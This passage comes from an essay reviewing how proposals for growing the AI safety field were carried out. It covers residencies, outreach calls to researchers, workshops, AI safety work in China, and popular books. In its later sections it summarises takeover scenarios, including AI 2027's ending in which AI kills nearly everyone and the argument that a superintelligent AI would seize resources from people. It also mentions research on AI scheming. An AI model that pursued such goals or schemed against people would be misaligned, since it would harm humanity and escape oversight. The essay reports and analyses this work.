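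Constellation's hiring gives the critics some support. It hired Katy Dybwad for business operations after she had spent six years running finance and operations at a nonprofit that grew to 40 people. That fits the rule about hiring accountants from outside. But Joseph De Wolk, one of its research program managers, joined after seven years at Tesla, and a senior colleague on his team had led engineers at software startups. If people like them do well, employers could fill more of these posts by giving experienced outsiders a short course than by training juniors.

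The Generator Residency is now the closest thing to the operations organization Wasil proposed. Its first cohort, described in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), spent three months in Berkeley. Some residents worked as chiefs of staff at new organizations. Others built a shared directory of talent or ran a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. The organizers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have a full-time one within a year, but this can't be checked until summer 2027. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and has since raised $50 million. In September it advertised for someone to lead the residency.

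This proposal has been partly carried out. The residency teaches people how to judge priorities, which Wasil cared about, but it has trained only 27 people, and many of them worked on their own projects instead of learning to run someone else's organization.

### An assistant or an organization?

Akash wanted the amplification organization to give Yudkowsky two more productive hours a week, or make Christiano between 1.01 and 1.5 times as effective. The commenter who preferred a personal assistant for Christiano thought all the top alignment researchers should have one, and that operations teams could handle some of the other tasks. The commenter suggested that an organization might still be useful if assistants could pass common tasks to it.

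Rough arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose a full-time assistant works 40 hours a week and saves a researcher two, and an hour of the assistant's time is worth as much as an hour of a median researcher's. Giving a median researcher an assistant would then lose the equivalent of 38 hours a week. But if the best researchers are as far above the median as Larsen and colleagues guessed, two of their hours are worth 100 to 200 of a median researcher's, and the assistant is well worth having. A shared service makes more sense for everyone else, and one helper would need to save two hours a week for each of more than 20 researchers to come out ahead.

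Some help of both kinds has been available. AI Safety Support was offering its free health coach in 2022, and the residency has since supplied a few chiefs of staff. One stream of MATS's founding track covers what MATS calls "research amplification", including operational work to help an alignment team grow. So only a small part of the amplification proposal has been carried out. These newer efforts help leaders with their organizations, but Wasil also wanted someone to find them therapists, nutritionists and friends.

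## Did the outreach reach established researchers, China and the public?

The three remaining proposals aimed to reach people outside the field: established researchers, people working on AI in China, and general readers. Vael Gates was already doing outreach to researchers when Wasil posted his list.

### From the Hub to Arkose

In February and March 2022 Gates, a postdoc at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers who had recently had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the top machine learning conferences. Gates explained the alignment problem and asked whether they were interested in working on it. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. About five months later Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 answered. According to Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something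 new in their work.

That is about one person in seven, a good result for a single conversation. But the researchers were answering the person who had interviewed them, and a "new action" could be small. Still, almost everyone replied, so the result doesn't depend much on who chose to answer.

Gates started the AI Safety Field Building Hub that July, with money from the FTX Future Fund, to do more of this. Its main experiment was a five-hour survey in which researchers read introductions to AI safety and answered questions about them. Of the 28 who completed the pilot, eight seemed interested in alignment afterwards, two of them highly, and two seemed aggravated. Gates thought the ratio was "not great" and wanted better numbers before expanding. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of the eight may have been interested already.

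*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reported that 28 machine learning researchers preferred technical texts, usually by others in their field, to philosophical ones.

The Hub closed in February 2023 as its FTX money ran out. Gates also admitted that it had missed two of its main aims, because it had hardly taken on any projects other people suggested and had not mentored newcomers to field-building. Gates found hiring and training people stressful, and the plan to train other interviewers never got going. More money would not have fixed this. The interviews had worked when Gates did them, but the Hub never found out whether anyone else could do them equally well.

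Gates's next organization, Arkose, did find other people to do it. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-on-one calls with 311 mid-career machine learning professionals. Staff introduced the risks, connected safety research to each person's specialty, and suggested jobs or grants. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of participants had only one.

Arkose invited 200 to 500 professionals a week to a call, and 2.3% responded. It found 179 of the people it spoke to by emailing researchers who had papers at the big conferences. At that response rate, 179 calls would take at least 7,800 invitations.

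Arkose reported that 78% of professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of the 311 professionals, or about 162, gave feedback, so the 78% represents about 126 people. The true figure for all 311 could be anywhere from 41%, if none of those who gave no feedback would have said the same, to 88%, if all of them would have.

In 2024, after 161 calls, Arkose had feedback from 86 people. About 53 of them expected the call to speed them up by up to three months, and 12 expected a gain of three months to a year. Three reported a significant change of direction. People gave this feedback straight after their calls, so these are predictions. Three changes of direction from 161 short calls could still be worth the cost if the three were good researchers and followed through.

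Funders evidently disagreed, or had better uses for the money. Arkose applied to every major funder of AI safety field-building and several minor ones, got little or no feedback, and closed. When asked why funders had turned it down, Arkose could only guess that they worried that clumsy outreach would put senior people off. That worry has some basis, since two researchers in the Hub's pilot were aggravated. But nobody published a case against the calls, so the closure is weak evidence that they didn't work.

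### Workshops, computing and philosophers

By then Gates had moved to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and invites machine learning researchers to workshops. The first workshop, in San Francisco in February 2023, drew 80 people, according to FAR.AI's *Past Events*. FAR.AI then began to hold many of its workshops alongside major conferences, when the people it wanted were already in town. The second was in New Orleans just before NeurIPS 2023, with 149 participants and more than 500 guests at an evening social, according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024). Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500 for it, or about $1,100 per participant.

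The series has continued, with more than 300 researchers at *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and more than 200 people at *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Established researchers can contribute criticism as well as labor. In London, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute argued that research on scheming by AI systems may be misleading because its methods are circular. He compared it to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s.

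FAR.AI publishes praise from attendees, but neither attendance nor praise shows that anybody changed what they work on. Many of the London speakers, such as Rohin Shah and Marius Hobbhahn, were already safety researchers. A list of attendees who had never worked on safety before, with what they were publishing two years later, would be much better evidence.

Wasil had also named the Center for AI Safety as a young group that might do some of this outreach. It instead gave academics things they needed for their research, and in February 2023 it began to offer safety researchers free use of a computing cluster. By the end of 2024 the cluster had served around 350 researchers and contributed to 109 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). In a survey of the cluster's users by the Center for AI Safety (2023), 70% of the labs that replied said their project would have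 been impossible at its current scale without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had sped them up significantly. Users of a free service have a reason to praise it, but the Center did at least ask them what would have happened without it.

The Center also hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months in 2023. Philosophy was one of the fields where Wasil had wanted someone to look for talent. The fellows wrote 21 papers, started three workshops at philosophy conferences, and arranged a special issue of a journal, which received more than 30 submissions. The special issue is the most interesting of these results because it gave philosophers outside the fellowship a reason to write about AI safety.

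Cheap events may do more per dollar than any of this, under generous assumptions. In a cost-effectiveness model made for the Center, a $5,200 social at NeurIPS was worth 150 years of research, adjusted for quality and relevance, while paying a talented scientist $500,000 for a year was worth 84. The social's value is high because the model assumes that it shifts a few hundred people's later research very slightly toward safety, a change that would be very hard to detect even if it were real.

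Wasil's proposal has been partly carried out. The workshops and the cluster serve established researchers, but Arkose, which came closest to his idea of picking out promising people and approaching them individually, has closed.

### A thousand safety papers

Whatever the cause, many more machine learning researchers now write about safety. For a 2026 count, a language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It identified 48 AI safety papers in 2022, or 1.0% of that year's papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which hadn't yet taken place.

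The counters could get the full text of 954 of the 2026 papers. They checked these for authors at known safety organizations and programs, and for acknowledgments of those groups or of safety funders. They found such a link in 150 papers (16%), compared with five out of nine in 2019. So most of the growth has come from people with no visible connection to field-building groups.

Although the outreach was aimed at outsiders, it may not have caused this. A researcher whom Arkose persuaded probably wouldn't thank Arkose in a paper, so the method can't distinguish people whom outreach convinced from people who never heard of it. There are also other good explanations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and safety problems that had been hypothetical became ones a graduate student could study on a laptop. The largest proportional jump, from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024, came when Arkose had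 barely started.

The classification adds some doubt because the model used only titles and abstracts, and its largest categories include interpretability and adversarial robustness, which people study for many reasons besides preventing catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety has itself argued that many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is, so a paper can be classified as safety research without making AI safer.

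Academics' attitudes have also changed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion, but says safety is now a "super, super hot topic". Their interest may be shallow, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

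### Research and outreach in China

For China, Wasil wanted research before outreach. He had heard that outreach there was neglected because EA leaders didn't understand the country.

Concordia, a Beijing organization now called Concordia AI, had already started on both. When jskatt posted the question *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* in 2022, a Concordia analyst replied that the organization had just finished the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Christiano and Shah, and Concordia had translated alignment texts to advertise the series. The analyst also said that two scientists on a committee that advises the government on AI had written about the risks of AGI, drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But many Chinese safety researchers focused on topics such as robustness and interpretability rather than on how to specify the right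 goals for an AI system.

Concordia AI has since come to closely resemble the think tank Wasil imagined. It published a long report on the state of AI safety in China in October 2023, an update in spring 2024 and another edition in 2026. Concordia AI says it briefed more than a dozen organizations on the first report, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind, and that its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave it to other attendees at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The reports provide the "deconfusion" Wasil asked for, and they reached governments and companies as well as EA.

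Concordia AI also has access inside China. Tse advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Concordia AI held a safety forum at the conference in 2025 and 2026. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan among the 2026 speakers. In July 2026, it launched a new version of a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models.

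The exchange now runs in both directions. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Other groups have brought Chinese and Western scientists together. Bengio, Stuart Russell and two senior Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in 2023, according to FAR.AI's *What's New at FAR.AI*. Two more followed in 2024. Participants at the second dialogue that year, in Venice, called for agreements on emergency preparedness, according to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024). At FAR.AI's July 2026 workshop, described in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Jiayu Shen of Alibaba presented the company's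 written rules for how its models should behave. Changyi Li of Fudan University showed a system that automatically generates realistic test situations. Models that looked safe in ordinary conditions often failed under pressure, and stronger models sometimes failed worse. Wasil hoped outreach might eventually lead to technical work like this, by people in China on problems his readers cared about.

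Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two months are weak evidence of a trend, because researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines. Most of the research groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers.

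Beijing's interest in safety also has causes unrelated to field-building. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) connects it to alarming events. The Chinese state also doesn't always mean by "safety" what Wasil meant. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue about catastrophic risks but warns that the Communist Party's political goals come first and limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do. It also argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

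Concordia AI's own reporting shows the limits of the outreach in China. Its *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of AGI, but gives this medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely to happen soon. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow down, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls to do so as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

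The China proposal counts as carried out, though Concordia AI had begun the work before Wasil wrote his list. Most of the evidence is Concordia's own account of whom it met and what it published. It is much harder to tell how far the work changed anyone's research or policy.

### A bestseller and a scenario

For the writing project, Wasil wanted a single text as rigorous as Bostrom's work, as popular as the philosopher Will MacAskill's, as clear as the blogger and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's, and as explicit about extinction as Yudkowsky's. Two works from 2025 come close, and Yudkowsky co-wrote one of them.

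He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. They argue that nobody chooses exactly what a modern AI system will end up wanting, because developers train these systems rather than design them piece by piece. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who invented contraception. They expect that a superintelligent system with similarly unplanned goals would want resources that people are using and would win the conflict over them, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake and try again.

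The book is explicit, and it made the *New York Times* bestseller list. Reviewers disagreed about how well it is written. David Shariatmadari in the *Guardian* found it clear, while Stephen Marche in the *New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual.

The arguments disappointed MacAskill, whose popularity Wasil had wanted to match. He thought the comparison with evolution was weak, since developers can test and correct their systems in ways that evolution could not. He also thought the book showed that an AI's goals would be imperfect but then assumed they would be catastrophic, and that it relied on a sudden jump in ability. The last point is the most important, because if systems improve gradually, developers can find failures in weaker models and fix them before stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fixes will stop working once a system can overpower people, and no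 test on a weaker system can settle whether they are right. The book states one position clearly, but it lacks the careful treatment of alternatives that makes *Superintelligence* rigorous.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about AI companies that automate their own research. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Thomas Larsen wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Larsen had given Wasil feedback on the 2022 list, but that doesn't mean the scenario came from the list. It fits better with the post on buying time that he and Wasil later co-wrote.

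The scenario's writers counted almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks. The scenario is easy to follow, and its darker ending is as explicit as Yudkowsky. Long appendices explain the forecasts, which is more than most popular writing on AI offers.

Those appendices gave critics something to check. A blogger called titotal went through the models behind the dates and attacked one assumption in particular. AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and in one version of the forecast each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then infinitely many doublings take

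*T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 10*T* months.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then in under four years AI could complete tasks of any length, whether it starts from tasks of a minute or an hour. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, and titotal thought *AI 2027* gave too little reason for it. Its authors replied that some speeding up is plausible, because a system that can manage a year-long project may need few new skills for a two-year one. They accepted some of the other criticisms. *AI 2027* is easier to check than the book, but its precise dates suggest more certainty than its models support.

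Sales and visits don't show how many minds either of them changed, and many readers of both were probably worried already. The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety organized a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to it directly. The center says the statement significantly affected the thinking of leaders in the US and UK, but it cites only that they answered or quoted it, which politicians can do without changing their plans.

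The writing proposal counts as built, though rigor is the most disputed of the four criteria. Asking for a single text may also have been a mistake, because the researchers in the Hub's pilot preferred technical papers by their peers, and a popular book may have little effect on the experts Wasil also wanted to reach. The Center published a textbook for students and readers without a technical background in December 2024, and 240 people took the accompanying online course.
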